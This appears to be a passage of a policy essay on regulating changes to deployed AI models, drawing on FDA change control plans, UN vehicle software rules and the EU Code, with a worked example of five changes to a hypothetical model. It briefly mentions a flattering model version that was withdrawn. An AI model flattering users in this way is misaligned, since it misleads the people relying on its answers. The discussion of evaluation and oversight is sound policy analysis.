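A company can use tests to block a new version only if it can keep using the old one. With a pinned snapshot, the company can keep the old version while it tests the new one, until the provider retires the old one. With an alias or a consumer app, the new version is already in service when the tests start, so the company can only switch to another model, change its prompts or turn the feature off. Deployers' tests therefore work well as a supplement to a regulator's rules, but only if providers keep both versions available long enough for testing.

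### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that rarely change better than software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for the plan to include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

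For example, a company whose software checks brain scans for signs of stroke might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Under the plan, the company could release the retrained software without a new application only if it met that standard. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, would need a new application.

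The provider of model X could submit a similar plan for its biology classifier. It might promise to test each new version on 300 prohibited requests and release it only if all 300 are blocked. Passing would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such requests get through. But a classifier that misses only 0.5% would fail 78% of the time, so the provider might prefer to negotiate a larger test that tolerates a few misses.

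Advance approval is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A medical device has a stated use, so the FDA knows which kinds of error to look for. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and a change meant to improve its programming could also make it better at hacking. Advance approval therefore suits changes with a narrow purpose, such as a classifier update, much better than further training of the whole model.

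UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates to vehicles, provides a way to identify which approval a piece of software belongs to. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. Before a manufacturer can sell a type of car, an authority approves its steering, brakes and other systems under separate UN regulations. The manufacturer can give the software relevant to each approval an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the regulation number. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN.

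Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects an approved system. If the update changes the steering in a way that requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must also change the identifier. An update to the music player leaves the identifier unchanged. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, with data for checking that the files are intact. An inspector can read the identifier from the car.

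An equivalent for hosted models would be an evaluation identifier in every API response. It would cover the weights, classifiers, system prompt and other parts that affect the evaluated behaviour, and would change whenever the provider changed one of them enough to need a new assessment. Customers could then see which evaluation applied to an answer. Abraham and Bucknall found no such link at any of the nine providers they studied. The provider would assign the identifier, as a carmaker does, so the regulator would still need audits to confirm that it is accurate.

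### Urgent safety fixes

Providers can object that requiring a full evaluation before a version change would delay the most important changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If it had needed a full evaluation first, the faulty version would have stayed in service while that was done, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. A similar delay in fixing a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards would give attackers more time to use it.

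The objection is sound against requiring a full evaluation before every change, but a regulator has other options. It can let providers return to an evaluated version at any time. For emergencies that this would not fix, it can approve certain kinds of change in advance, such as blocking more requests or withdrawing a tool, and require testing afterwards. For example, a provider might have to log the change within a day, run a short test within five working days, and reverse the change if the test finds a serious problem.

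The EU Code already allows some flexibility here. Signatories have to update a Model Report if a change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and a stricter classifier would usually strengthen that case. They can also deliver an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report. The extension covers only delivery of the report, so if a deliberate change requires a full assessment, the provider still has to complete it before release.

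A safety fix released without prior testing still needs testing afterwards, because fixing one problem can cause another. The less flattering version of GPT-6 Luna, for instance, made more factual errors. A provider could also label an ordinary commercial update as a safety fix to avoid prior testing. Limiting the exception to a short list of changes, and publishing how often each provider uses it, would make this harder.

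### Certifying a version or sampling the service

A regulator could continuously sample the live service instead of certifying a version. It would then measure the system people use, including serving faults and changes the provider failed to report. It would not have to define what counts as a substantial modification, and providers could update their models whenever they liked, as long as the results stayed within agreed limits.

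Such sampling is practical because running the 200 tasks once a week takes 10,400 attempts a year, about as many as ten sets of five runs. If the regulator has a precise earlier score for comparison, one week's result, with a standard error of 2.2 points, would have about a 61% chance of detecting a true 5-point fall at the 5% significance level. The average of four weeks' results would have a more than 99% chance. Weekly tests at that significance level would also raise two or three false alarms a year, so the regulator would have to retest before acting.

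The weakness of sampling is that it finds a problem only after users have been exposed to it, in this example for up to a month. That delay may be acceptable for a fall in the quality of medical answers, which the provider can reverse, but not for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model doesn't take back the help it has given. A regulator with an ordinary account also can't test the model with its safeguards turned off.

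The choice between evaluating a model before a change and sampling its behavior afterwards should depend on whether the harm can be undone. Models should be evaluated for dangerous capabilities before release and again before any change that could increase them, while ordinary quality and reliability can be checked mainly by sampling. EU rules already combine the two approaches by having providers assess systemic risks before release and continuously afterwards. Signatories of the Code also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, which removes part of the legal risk created by providers' terms of service.

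### Five changes to model X

Suppose model X has had a full evaluation and its provider now plans five changes. None would count as creating a new model under the Commission's guidelines, because the provider makes all of them itself. The table gives one reasonable classification, and its second column shows whether each change is on Abraham and Bucknall's list of components.

| Change | On the list? | Short test | When to repeat the full evaluation |
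|---|---|---|---|
| New safety classifier | Yes | Prohibited and harmless requests; the 200 tasks with classifiers on | Only the parts about safeguards, if more prohibited requests get through or the score rises too far |
| Quantized copy | No | Equivalence test on the 200 tasks, plus refusals | If the copy fails the equivalence test |
| Prompt edit | Yes | The 200 tasks in the affected product; a log entry is enough for corrections of fact or spelling | If the change in score exceeds the margin |
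| Further training | No | Bridging test with and without safeguards, partly on new tasks | If the bridging test fails, or if the training targets a skill relevant to a dangerous capability |
| Serving-software upgrade | No | Log probabilities on fixed prompts; one run of the 200 tasks | If a difference remains after engineers have looked for a fault |

The classifier matters because model X is close to the 50% threshold. The current classifier blocks 30 tasks, 24 of which the model would otherwise pass, and this keeps the score at 43%. With a looser classifier that blocked only 10 of the 30, the model would pass about 16 more tasks and its score would rise to 51%. The change would not affect the weights or the 55% score without classifiers, so the specialists would not have to repeat their work on the model's underlying abilities. If the new classifier is stricter and urgently needed, the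 provider could release it first and test it within days.

Providers usually quantize a model to save money while preserving its behaviour, so they should be willing to show that the behaviour is preserved. Even small prompt edits deserve caution, since Anthropic's internal testing missed the effect of its word limit in a prompt.

A model most needs a new evaluation after further training, which can alter any ability, including ones the developer did not mean to change. Refusals can hide the effect unless the test includes a version without safeguards. A serving upgrade gives the least reason to retest, because it should change nothing except rounding. If the difference is larger than rounding would explain, something is probably broken and needs repair before anyone spends two weeks on an evaluation.

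The provider should compare each changed version with the last one that had a full evaluation, rather than with the version just before it. Four updates that each raise the success rate by 2 points could each look harmless compared with the previous version, but together they would raise it from 45% to 53%. For this comparison, the provider has to keep the whole evaluated system available to testers until a newer version has passed a full evaluation.
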